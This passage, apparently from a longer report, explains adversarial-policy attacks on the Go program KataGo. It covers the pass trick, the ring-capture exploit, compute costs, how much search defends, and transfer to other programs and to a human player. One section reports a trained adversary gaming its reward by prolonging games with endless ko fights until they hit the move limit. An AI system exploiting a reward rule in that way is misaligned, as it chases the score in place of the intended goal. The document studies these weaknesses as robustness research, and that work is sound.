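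The curriculum in the original attack also required more access than the threat model mentions, because the opponents included the victim's predecessors, which the developer of a commercial program would probably keep private. Tseng and colleagues didn't need the predecessors. Every victim in their repeated rounds of attack and defence was vulnerable at one visit, so they could build a curriculum just by increasing the victim's search. But their attackers started from adversaries that had already beaten KataGo, so this doesn't show that a randomly initialised network could learn from the same curriculum.

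### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues trained on several kinds of graphics processor. They measured how fast each kind generated games and converted the total into V100 GPU-days.

| | Pass adversary | Original cyclic adversary | 2022 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223.2 | at least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's compute | 0.13% | 14.0% | – |
| Training games | 91,800 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
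| Share of KataGo's games | 0.16% | 1.8% | – |
| V100 seconds per game | 19 | 190 | 24 |

The last row, calculated by dividing the others, shows that each of the cyclic adversary's games took about eight times as much compute as one of KataGo's. This is why the adversary needed 14% of KataGo's compute but under 2% of its games. Most of that compute was used at the end of the curriculum. At 131,072 visits, a victim that makes 175 moves in a game searches about 23 million positions, while the adversary, at 600 visits, searches about 105,000. The pass adversary faced only opponents without search, so its share of the compute is close to its share of the games.

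Much of the cyclic adversary's training went into making it reliable against very deep search. After 750 GPU-days (4.7% of KataGo's compute), it won about 65% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days (7.6%), about half of its training, it won 94%, and the remaining thousand or so GPU-days added less than two percentage points at that setting.

The figure for KataGo is an estimate that rests on several assumptions. One stage of its training, run on its developers' own machines, is known to have used 28 V100s for 14 days, 36 for 24 days and 46 for 119 days, or 6,730 GPU-days in all. That stage produced 1.23 billion training positions. The 2022 network had trained on 2.9 billion, with most of the extra positions supplied by volunteers' computers. If compute grew in proportion to positions, the full training would have taken a little under 15,900 GPU-days.

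This estimate should be a lower bound, because the volunteers used larger networks and more search for each position. But KataGo also reuses evaluations of positions it has already seen, which typically cuts the compute needed for a search by 20% to 50%. If the volunteers' games reused far more evaluations than the earlier games did, the true figure could be lower than this estimate. Tseng and colleagues later made a higher estimate, which suggests that the true figure is not lower.

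The table's figures for the adversaries cover only the training runs that produced them. Wang and colleagues had also trained against checkpoint 469 in earlier experiments, so the whole project took more training than the table shows. The figures for the successful runs are more useful for judging how hard it is to attack KataGo again with a method that already works.

### What can go wrong

Training can settle into a *local optimum*, a strategy that no small change improves even though a very different one would do better. The pass adversary, for example, almost always beat victims that didn't search, so it had no incentive to try anything else, but its trick hardly worked once the victim searched a little. The attacker in *Approximate Exploitability* reached a similar local optimum, winning at Go by exploiting how the AlphaZero replica handled scoring at the end of the game. Wang and colleagues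 got past the pass trick only by making it impossible and training again.

The cyclic adversary also used weaker strategies for much of its training. The team's expert sampled games from throughout its 545 million training steps. Early on, it beat the weak checkpoint 39 without any strategy that a person could describe. By about 220 million steps, it consistently beat the 2022 network when that network played without search. It usually won by surrounding a large group that was short of liberties, and only sometimes ring-shaped, while leaving many of its own stones in atari around it.

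This attack almost always failed against a victim searching 4,096 visits. The victim could usually still save itself until one move before the capture, so a modest search was enough to detect the danger. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly built rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. Then it began to produce rings that could no longer be saved at least three moves before the capture, and its results against deep search improved quickly.

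A flat stretch in a training curve is therefore hard to interpret. Tseng and colleagues note that the original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. One of their own attackers stalled similarly, and they could not tell whether it had reached its limit or was about to improve. Over repeated rounds of attack and defence, three of their nine attackers did poorly against their opponents at higher visit counts. The last attacker then beat all three opponents, which suggests that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

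The starting network also influences which exploit the training finds. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues started from the weights of checkpoint 63, an early KataGo network, instead of random weights. The resulting adversary won by setting up sekis, positions in which neither side should move. The researchers had patched the victim to bar it from passing, so it had to play in the sekis and lost its stones. The adversary consistently beat the patched victim but lost to KataGo without the patch, so the weakness it exploited came from the patch.

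Tseng and colleagues tried starting the attacker from the victim's own weights, but its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which point other runs had made clear progress. They can't rule out that it would have risen later, but the result fits the argument for starting from random weights, which is that a network that already plays Go well explores less.

They saw the same dependence when they started from earlier adversaries. Two runs began from a snapshot of the cyclic adversary taken before it had learned to build rings. One found a completely new exploit, and the other found a different kind of ring. Runs from later snapshots, which could already build the ring, all produced variations on it. To find out how many kinds of weakness a program has, researchers should therefore vary the starting point as well as train for longer.

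*Overfitting* is a different problem, in which an adversary gets better against its current victim and worse against others. While the pass adversary was learning to beat the 2022 network almost every time, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to around 22%, even though checkpoint 127 was the weaker player and the adversary had beaten it earlier in the same run. Adversaries trained against each network did better against that one than against the other. KataGo's training method probably contributes, because it draws on a window of recent games, and once the games against an old opponent have dropped out, the adversary is no longer trained to beat it.

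Overfitting does little harm to an attacker with a single target, but it makes one adversary's failure weaker evidence that a program is safe. The cyclic adversary's later strategy worked well against checkpoint 127 but poorly against the much weaker checkpoint 39. According to the expert, checkpoint 39 makes many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happen to save the threatened group. It doesn't seem any better than the stronger networks at recognizing the trap.

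The win rate during training can also overstate an adversary's strength. KataGo explores more and plays less strongly with its training settings than with its match settings, so an adversary may be training against a weaker victim than the one it will face. In one of Tseng and colleagues' runs, the win rate was about 14% higher in training than in test games. They changed the victim's settings to match the tests and had to move the curriculum back from 1,024 visits to 256.

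Another of their adversaries learned to prolong games with endless ko fights until 59% of them reached the 900-move limit on training games. At that point the program stopped play and scored the board as it stood. The long games slowed training and risked rewarding the adversary for positions that looked won at the cutoff but would have been lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut their share to 22%. They then set the score for these games to −1.6, worse than the −1.35 for the heaviest possible ordinary defeat, and the adversary stopped stalling.

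## The first exploit: tricking KataGo into passing

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search. By human standards it was far behind in these games, and it won only because KataGo passed too soon.

### How the trick works

According to FAR AI's *Pass attack*, a page of example games, the adversary claims a modest area in one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them but passes before doing so. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Tromp-Taylor scoring gives the adversary its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the stray stones.

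In an invented example, the adversary plays Black and holds a corner of 110 points, 40 of them stones and the rest empty. Another 20 black stones lie scattered elsewhere. KataGo, playing White, has 60 stones on the board, and the remaining 171 points are empty but touch both colours, so they count for neither player. If both players pass now, Black has 130 points and White has 66.5 including komi, so Black wins by 63.5. If KataGo captured the 20 stones before passing, it would own everything outside the corner and win by 147.5.

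The corner counts for Black only because it contains no white stones. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, explained in a Reddit thread about the paper that if White had even one dead stone there, the corner would not count for Black either, and White would win by komi. In the invented example, moving one of White's 60 stones into the corner would make White the winner by 66.5 to 60.

On boards of 12×12 and smaller, the adversary sometimes plays around the edge instead of in one corner, but it still wins by getting KataGo to pass early.

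### How wrong KataGo was

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against KataGo's network playing without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The adversary's network judged the same games accurately. It predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time and won 98.8%. At its second-to-last move, its typical error in predicting the outcome was under two points, compared with about 223 for KataGo. Even a much smaller network can therefore learn to judge these positions. The researchers conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because the adversary's games look very different from KataGo's self-play games. The comparison supports this, since the adversary's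 main advantage was having trained on such games.

A person who keeps playing instead of passing can easily beat the pass adversary. FAR AI's *Human games* includes two games in which Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 314.5 and 253.5 points.

### Why a little search defeats it

The loss is only two passes away, so KataGo's search can find it by trying a pass and then a pass in reply. The game ends in that line, and the search uses the actual score instead of the value head's mistaken estimate. A search of a few visits may not try the reply, though, because it relies on the same policy head to suggest the opponent's moves.

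The results fit this account. Simulating the victim's search exactly raised the adversary's win rate at 8 visits from 15% to 88%, but even then it won only 8% of games at 16 visits and could not exploit KataGo from 32 visits on. Giving the adversary more visits did not help. In the games it lost at 8 visits, KataGo had played on until the board was nearly full.

The first version of the paper claimed more, reporting in its abstract a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". Wu tried to reproduce the result and confirmed that the adversary's positions raised the probability the policy head gave to passing. But with even a tiny amount of search, he couldn't get KataGo to pass in the positions where it had passed in the published game records. One suspected cause was a bug in the code that plays KataGo against itself. The published paper's figures at 16 and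 32 visits largely agree with Wu's findings.

Wu also objected, in xutw21's thread, to the word "near-superhuman". He argued that a program that only just reaches superhuman strength with 64 visits does so in normal positions, and should be expected to need more visits in positions this strange. But he didn't dismiss the research. He pointed out that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another program built on the AlphaZero method, had badly misjudged lines of a complicated opening called the "flying dagger", and that experienced human players could exploit this. KataGo handles the opening only because he manually added positions from it to the training.

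### Cruder attacks

If KataGo passes too early whenever the board looks odd, an attacker might not need any training. Wang and colleagues tested this with four hand-coded programs:

- *Edge* plays random legal moves on the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- *Spiral* fills the same ring in counterclockwise order.
- *Random* plays any legal move.
- *Mirror Go* copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

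Each of them passes when the victim has passed and a second pass would win.

Edge, the best of the four, won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. None of them worked well once KataGo had at least 4 visits. Their wins were usually by komi, so they almost never won as Black. This is to be expected of an attack that only scatters stones. If nearly all the empty points touch both colours, each side scores little more than its stones on the board, the two totals are about equal, and komi decides the game. The trained adversary adds an area that counts for it alone, so it wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

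Without search, Checkpoint 127, the adversary's first training opponent, lost every game to both Edge and Random. So a program with no knowledge of Go can exploit part of the weakness. The later network was less vulnerable to these programs, and only a trained opponent beat it nearly every time.

### The dispute over the rules

Go players soon noticed that KataGo would have won these games under the rules people use. He (2022) reported on the AI news site Synced that members of the Go and machine-learning communities were questioning the result for this reason.

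In a LessWrong discussion titled *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a frequent Go player attributed the result to "an artifact of the automatic scoring system". The commenter wrote that KataGo had correctly seen that the black stones were dead and that no further move would have gained it a point. Another player, who had learned the game as a child, compared the result to declaring that five stones in a row wins and then claiming to have beaten KataGo.

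Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who later joined the researchers, made a more precise objection on Reddit. KataGo's self-play rules do not require a player to capture dead stones inside pass-alive territory. Pelrine inferred that KataGo had learned it could leave dead stones alone and was then penalized for this in the test. He suspected that the exploit was "not an attack on the model so much as on the documentation".

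Gleave replied that the researchers had used KataGo's own scoring code, unmodified. The exception for dead stones is much narrower than Pelrine had thought. In the example games, KataGo's walls were not pass-alive, because Black could capture them if White kept passing, so KataGo's training rules would have scored these positions as losses too. On LessWrong, another of the researchers added that none of the area-scoring rules KataGo has ever supported would have given it the win.

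The researchers also ruled out the idea that KataGo was passing because of features meant for play against people. One, "friendlyPassOk", encourages it to pass when the game seems nearly over, and another lets it propose which stones are dead. The researchers had switched all of these features off. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and Wu estimated that "a few %" of its training data used the exact rules of the tests, or 10% to 20% if one ignores differences that don't matter here.

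Pelrine came to think there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules going on". The frequent player on LessWrong also withdrew the objection, after someone pointed out that KataGo stops passing when it searches more. This is the best evidence against a mismatch of rules, because a program playing by different rules would keep passing however long it searched. KataGo stops as soon as it checks what happens after two passes, since the search then shows that it is about to lose.

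Some critics accepted all this but still thought the exploit didn't matter much. One LessWrong commenter compared KataGo to a driver on a road strewn with lifelike dummies of children and a few real children. A tired driver will eventually hit a child, but nobody would redesign driving lessons around such a road. By the same reasoning, training KataGo to spot these positions would use up part of its network, or make it slow to pass against people, without improving its play in ordinary games. Another commenter counted the pass in KataGo's favour because it behaved as a human player would want. That goes too far, since KataGo plays on as soon as it looks ahead, which means the pass was a mistake.

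The researchers are right that KataGo made a real error under rules it had trained on and was told to follow. But as critics pointed out, the error came from the policy and value heads playing without search, which is not how people normally use KataGo. When a Reddit user complained that the researchers had broken one component and drawn conclusions about the whole system, Gleave called it "a fair criticism". He noted that some bots on KGS play without search and still beat strong players, but he agreed that the attack needed to work against more of the system.

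### The patch and its side effect

The researchers' patch for the second training run takes effect after the search finishes. It sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. It also forbids moves inside that territory, because KataGo, unable to pass, might otherwise fill in its own liberties there until the opponent could capture the whole group.

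The patched program won all 1,600 of its test games against the pass adversary. Since the patch affects little besides passing, this confirms that KataGo had been losing because it passed early. The patch weakened KataGo by only about 30 Elo points. Against the unpatched version, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. The hand-coded attacks also failed against it, though Mirror Go won very occasionally.

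Wang and colleagues don't recommend the patch as a real repair. It makes KataGo play on in games that are already decided, which frustrates human opponents, and it relies on hand-written knowledge of Go. In the Reddit thread, Wu had asked whether the weakness was like those of image classifiers, which are almost impossible to fix, or whether the network had seen too few such positions. He suggested training the network on them, freezing it and attacking it again. The patch doesn't settle this question, because it leaves the network unchanged.

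The patch also created a new weakness. In a seki, the points between the two groups are not safe territory for either player, so the patched program has to play there. In the corner seki described earlier, the unpatched network with 128 visits passes and wins, while the patched one plays into the corner and loses. More search can't prevent this, because the ban on passing applies after the search is over.

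An attack on the patched program might therefore not show a weakness in KataGo itself, as with the adversary that won by setting up sekis. When the second training run produced an adversary that captured rings of stones, the researchers also tested it against the unpatched network.

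## The second exploit: capturing a circular group

The second adversary had trained only against patched networks, but it also beat the unpatched 2022 network. Without search, the patched 2022 network lost all 1,048 of its test games and the unpatched one lost all 1,000. Wang and colleagues checked that the adversary was not winning through the passing trick. It wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones, so the dispute over scoring dead stones doesn't arise. It also keeps winning when KataGo searches deeply, which the pass adversary could not do.

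### How the trap works

The trap centres on a small group of the adversary's stones that a good player would normally consider dead. KataGo's stones form a closed ring around it. Outside the ring, the adversary builds a loose wall that cuts the ring off from KataGo's other groups. If the ring can't make two eyes, KataGo has to capture the stones inside it, capture part of the wall, or connect the ring to a safe group. It usually has plenty of time to do one of these, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

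An invented example shows how one move can decide the race between the groups. Suppose KataGo plays Black and it is Black's turn. The ring and the white group inside it have five liberties each and share none, and the wall is secure. If Black starts filling the inside group's liberties now, it captures that group on its fifth move, when the ring still has one liberty left. If Black plays elsewhere, White starts first and captures the ring on its own fifth move, which is nine moves after Black's mistake, counting both players' moves. Black can do nothing in between to prevent it. With *n* liberties on each side, the capture comes 2*n* − 1 moves after the mistake, so with two liberties each it would come after three moves.

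The ring can therefore be doomed while it still has several liberties and faces no immediate capture. KataGo's network rates such a ring as safe, so the search has to find the danger by itself.

Capturing the ring nearly always decides the game because so many points change hands. If a ring of 45 stones encloses 15 points, KataGo's score estimate includes all 60. When the adversary captures the ring, KataGo loses those 60 points and the adversary gains them, so the score shifts by 120 and KataGo's lead of 50 becomes a deficit of 70. *Cyclic attack*, a page of example games on the project's website, shows boards from three games in which the adversary had captured 68, 56 and 51 stones, while KataGo had captured six, three and three.

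The trap also needs space. In tests against the 2022 network at 8,192 visits, the adversary built rings and won only on boards of 12×12 or larger. An 11×11 board has just 121 points, which leaves little room for a large ring with one group inside it and a wall around it.

### One game, move by move

Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a 6-dan player, annotated a typical game. The victim was the patched 2022 network, playing Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary, playing White with 600 visits, was a version from 498 million steps into its training, slightly before the final one. The adversary won by 83.5 points after 298 moves, according to *Game analysis*, the project's page on this game.

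The adversary played poor, unconventional moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agreed that a strong human would have had a large advantage in the same position.

At move 20, the adversary began to build the inside group by making what Pelrine calls a "square 4" group in one quarter of the board, a tactic he saw in game after game. Go players use this term for a group whose only room for eyes is a two-by-two block of points. Such a group is normally dead even if its owner moves first, because when the owner fills one point, the opponent takes the middle of the remaining three and the group can't make a second eye.

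Elsewhere, the adversary kept mostly to the second and third lines from the edge and let KataGo take control of the centre. Pelrine suspects this later helped the adversary. A player already strong in an area can safely ignore an opponent's moves there, and KataGo did so while the adversary built its wall.

At move 74, the adversary began using its "dead" stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left. Surrounding them took more than 100 moves, during which KataGo's stones around the small group became an isolated group that looped round and connected to itself.

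KataGo's last chance to save its ring came at move 189, and it would have won by a huge margin if it had. Pelrine thought that any human at KataGo's usual level would have found a saving move at once, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one too. KataGo played elsewhere and could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover. (One sentence of the published commentary attributes move 189 to the adversary, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the diagram's caption describes the move as KataGo's missed chance.)

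### KataGo's estimates during the game

Wang and colleagues compared the two players' estimates of who was winning at each turn. In a typical game that KataGo lost, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, then suddenly predicted a loss, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

They also averaged the error of these estimates over many games at 4,096 visits. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A 99% estimate of winning has an error of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, if the player then loses, while a 50% estimate has an error of about 0.7 either way. In the games that KataGo lost, the error stayed high for most of the game and fell close to its level in self-play only 40 to 50 moves from the end. Play continues after the capture, so KataGo usually corrected its estimate when the game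 was already lost.

The change is not always a single drop. In another published game, the unpatched network played White with 4,096 visits and lost by 140.5 points after 347 moves. For 25 moves before the capture, its estimate swung back and forth:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
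| 272 | under 1% |
| 273 | the adversary captures the ring |

KataGo rated the game as lost at move 250, 23 moves before the capture, but two turns later it again rated its win as almost certain. The two sides were fighting a ko during these moves, so some of the swings may reflect real changes in the position. But the adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme, which suggests that the outcome was uncertain throughout and that KataGo was overconfident in both directions.

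### How often it works

These are the results for the final adversary, playing with 600 visits a move against the 2022 network:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | unpatched | 50 | 82% |
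| 10 million | unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better against the unpatched network at 4,096 visits, so, unlike the adversary that set up sekis, it was not relying on a weakness that the patch had introduced.

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. With 36 wins out of 50, the 95% interval for the true win rate is about 58% to 84%. An appendix to the paper gives 76.7% for the same setting, which is within that range. To finish these games in a reasonable time, KataGo ran many lines of search in parallel, 10 at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. Parallel search tends to weaken its play for a fixed number of visits, so a victim that searched ten million positions one at a time might have lost somewhat less often.

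Even so, this is far more search than anyone normally uses. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so KataGo would need more than a week to play its half of a 350-move game. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many visits when it beat four top professionals.

When the attack fails, the adversary usually loses heavily, because it has given up most of the board to build the trap. In the example games at 4,096 visits, it won eight games by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. Against an opponent using ten million visits, it lost one game by 282.5 points.

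Pelrine also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, KataGo had built a ring or something one stone short of a ring. In four of them, the trap worked but the adversary missed its chance to capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. KataGo may have recognised the danger, but most of these moves were also ordinary ways of tidying up a won game, so it may sometimes escape by accident.

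People are much less vulnerable to the cyclic adversary. The Go novice on the team who had easily beaten the pass adversary also beat this one, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers then ran the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was handicapped in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

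### How the strategy changed during training

Pelrine traced how the attack developed by studying sample games at intervals of about a tenth of the adversary's 545 million training steps. At each point he reviewed five games against each of four patched opponents: checkpoints 39 and 127 without search, and the 2022 network both without search and with 4,096 visits.

Every win by the adversary came from a key capture that the victim had misjudged. He found no game in which the victim simply played too cautiously and fell behind. The kind of group that the adversary captured changed, as did how early the victim had to react.

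In the earliest games, the victim could usually save its stones until just before the capture. These games suggest that early versions of KataGo without search have trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position.

At around 220 million steps, when the adversary was attacking large groups with few liberties, the victim's decisive mistake was often to connect two of its groups. The connecting stone filled one of their last two liberties, so the adversary could capture everything on its next turn. In one game against the 2022 network, Black should have given up some stones at the bottom of the board to save its main group. Instead, it played a move that left its whole right side open to capture. Black had more chances to escape while the players exchanged a few moves on the left, but it took none of them, and White captured the right side.

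This strategy required the adversary to give up most of the board, since a large target takes up a lot of space. The stones it left in atari were also a risk, because capturing one could save the threatened group. Checkpoint 39's habit of defending needlessly helped it against this strategy, though the adversary still won a fair number of their games.

When the adversary began targeting circular groups, at around 270 million training steps, it still surrounded the group with kos and stones in atari, as in its earlier strategy. These often let the victim save itself until very late, and a victim with 4,096 visits usually did.

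The adversary's win rate against an opponent using 4,096 visits stayed low at first, and the only sign of progress was that its average losing margin gradually shrank. Its win rate then rose sharply. Anyone training a similar attacker could watch the score as well as the win rate before deciding to give up.

### Whether more search cures the weakness

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly and no trap would work. The practical question is whether a feasible amount of search is enough to prevent the exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

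The search has trouble finding the capture because the policy head gives low probability to the moves that lead to it. As a rough illustration, suppose the search sends a tenth of its visits to the right move at every step. A capture three moves away would get one visit in 1,000, so a search of 1,600 visits would probably reach it. A capture eight moves away would get one visit in 100 million, so even ten million visits would probably miss it. The real search does better because it sends more visits to a line once it starts to look good, but a few extra moves still make a capture much harder to find.

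The falling win rates in the table suggest that search helps the victim, but Wang and colleagues give three other possible explanations. The adversary's search assumes that the victim plays without looking ahead, which becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. The adversary also has less experience of such opponents, since its training stopped at 131,072 visits. Finally, a victim that searches more may simply build fewer rings, without judging them any better.

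To get around these problems, the researchers tested KataGo on fixed positions. Pelrine reviewed games that the patched network, using 1,600 visits, had lost to the 498-million-step adversary. In ten of them, he identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. He chose positions where the good and bad moves were clear, because in many others KataGo could postpone the decision with a threat that the adversary had to answer. The researchers then let KataGo search each position for longer and recorded which move it ranked highest.

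They did the same for six positions from the same pairing in which the adversary could capture the ring just three moves after the victim's mistake. These were the shortest traps in a larger sample of games.

| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Ten positions: undecided | Ten positions: losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
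| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions and in five of the six short traps. In the remaining short trap, it still chose a losing move with a million visits but found a winning one with 2.5 million. This is good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, since the positions were the same at every setting. But KataGo still failed in two of the ten positions with 500,000 visits, over 300 times as many as the victim had used in the games.

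In a test on harder positions, the researchers took five random games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary while using a million visits per move. They again found KataGo's last chance to win in each game and gave it a billion visits there. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times more than programs typically use in computer Go tournaments, and at the speed mentioned earlier it would take over four days per move. The researchers concluded that search alone is unlikely to fix the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

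The two tests differ mainly in the trap positions they used. KataGo solved eight of the ten positions in the first test with about 300 times more search, but none of the five in the second with a thousand times more. The ten positions came from an adversary whose training opponents had searched at most 256 positions a move. The five came from its successor, which had trained against opponents searching up to 131,072 and had already beaten KataGo at a million visits in those games. Both sets consist of positions that KataGo had got wrong, so neither test shows how often that much search would save it in a full game.

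### Traps set further ahead

The final adversary's traps seem harder to detect because the victim's decisive mistake comes more moves before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured this with *moves-to-capture*, the number of moves between the victim's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. They counted the moves on the fastest route to the capture, plus any delaying moves the victim actually played, since those could also have distracted its search.

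The comparison used 25 random wins by the earlier adversary against a victim searching with 1,600 visits, and 25 by the final adversary against a victim searching with ten million. One game was replaced because it contained an unusually complicated triple ko. The traps averaged 6.4 moves in the earlier adversary's games and 8.4 in the final adversary's, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Six of the earlier adversary's traps were three moves long, while none of the final adversary's was shorter than five. The final adversary's positions were also more complicated and gave the victim more plausible moves to consider.

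The most natural explanation is that the final adversary learned to prefer longer traps because short ones had stopped working against the deeper searches in its training. But the sample includes only games that the adversary won, and a victim with ten million visits would have escaped from many of the short traps. This effect could account for a good part of the difference, although Wang and colleagues argue that it can't be substantial because the adversary won 76.7% of its games. Removing the six shortest traps, about a quarter of the earlier sample, raises that sample's average from 6.4 to 7.4, which is half of the gap. The rest probably reflects a change in how the adversary plays, and Pelrine's sample games from its training support this.

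More search therefore makes KataGo harder to beat, but an attacker can train against the deeper search and recover much of what it lost. The attacker can prepare in advance, while KataGo has to run the extra search at every move of every game. Search seems to help more once KataGo's network has learned something about rings. For example, *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that a later cyclic attack on a repaired network won 91.5% of its games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

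## Testing the exploit on other programs and in human hands

In all the games described so far, the adversary played KataGo, the program it had trained to beat. It did badly even against some of KataGo's earlier networks, so the weakness might have been a quirk of the 2022 network. A *transfer test* checks this by trying an attack developed against one program on another. If programs trained by separate groups make the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share, such as the type of network or self-play. Transfer also matters for security because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker could practise on a program that anyone can download and then attack a private one.

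### The unchanged adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The researchers tested the final cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training, a strict test known as *zero-shot transfer*. The adversary's search still modeled the replies of KataGo's 2022 network, so it kept predicting moves that its new opponents didn't play.

Leela Zero used its final network, from February 2021, with up to 40,000 visits a move, and ELF used its final network with 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against the 2022 network with 128 visits, about the number at which Wang and colleagues consider that network superhuman.

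The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates could be from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF, so the results don't show that either program is more resistant.

These rates are well below 97%, but they are far too high for a player this weak. By the estimates given earlier, ELF at 80,000 visits has a rating of about 4,395. A player who won 3.5% of games against it by ordinary means would be rated about 576 points lower, at roughly 3,820, close to the best human in the world. The adversary loses to novices, so it could only have won those games by exploiting a flaw that ELF shares with KataGo.

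*Transfer*, the project's page on these games, includes two of the wins over Leela Zero. The adversary won one by 354.5 points as Black and the other by 367.5 as White. With a komi of 6.5, these are the largest margins possible on a board of 361 points, so Leela Zero ended both games with no points on the board. The researchers had switched off resignation, and the games lasted 625 and 778 moves. The page also includes six losses by 21.5 to 52.5 points, much smaller margins than in the adversary's published losses to KataGo. That may be because Leela Zero, unlike KataGo, doesn't try to increase its margin once it is winning.

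David Wu, KataGo's developer, had seen other programs misjudge ring-shaped groups before the adversary existed. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a thread on a Go forum, he recalled testing Leela Zero, ELF and probably MiniGo, another program built on the AlphaZero method, in 2020 or 2021, around the time the weakness first came to light. All of them made the same mistake as KataGo. As far as Wang and colleagues know, though, nobody had yet used the flaw to win games. Wu added that the moves needed to bring about a ring could differ between programs by chance. This would help to explain why an adversary trained against KataGo so seldom succeeded against other programs.

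All these programs use convolutional networks, which pass information across the board from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer. Cyclic attacks later also beat a program that uses a transformer, a different type of network.

### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the expert who had annotated the adversary's games, learned the strategy from those records and then played it without computer help during the games. Unlike the adversary, he couldn't query the victim's network and saw only the moves on the board.

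Wang and colleagues describe his method in three steps:

1. Set up an inside group, and let or lure the program into surrounding it with a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.

Throughout the game, the player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

In his game as White against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inside group in place by move 36. At move 95 he reached a position where Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring, and KataGo did so. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo still had time to save it but didn't. By move 210 it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board, and it resigned.

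His game against Leela Zero at the same setting was riskier. At move 95 he passed up a safe connecting move to try to surround the ring. He had surrounded it by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups. It did not, and it resigned after losing the ring by move 199.

These are his results against programs that nobody had deliberately defended against him:

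| Opponent | Handicap he gave | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | none | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | 3, 5 and 9 stones | won every game |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | none | won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | none | won |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | none | won |

JBXKata005, ranked 9 dan, was the strongest bot on KGS at the time, and its owner had no connection with the researchers. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it, so his true win rate could be as low as 68%, which would still be extraordinary. FAR AI reports that in the game he lost, he captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. For the game at 100,000 visits, KataGo used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament and that should have been at least as strong as the 2022 network.

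The handicap games are the strongest evidence that Pelrine won through the exploit and not just by playing well. An early move is worth roughly 13 points, about twice the usual komi, so nine stones gave the bot, as Black, a head start of around 110 points. No human could overcome that against a 9-dan opponent through better play, but capturing a large ring can shift the score by even more. The larger handicap made the first step slightly harder, because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inside group from the start. By move 141 he had closed his wall around the ring, but the wall had many defects. The bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones, yet it did neither and resigned after 227 moves.

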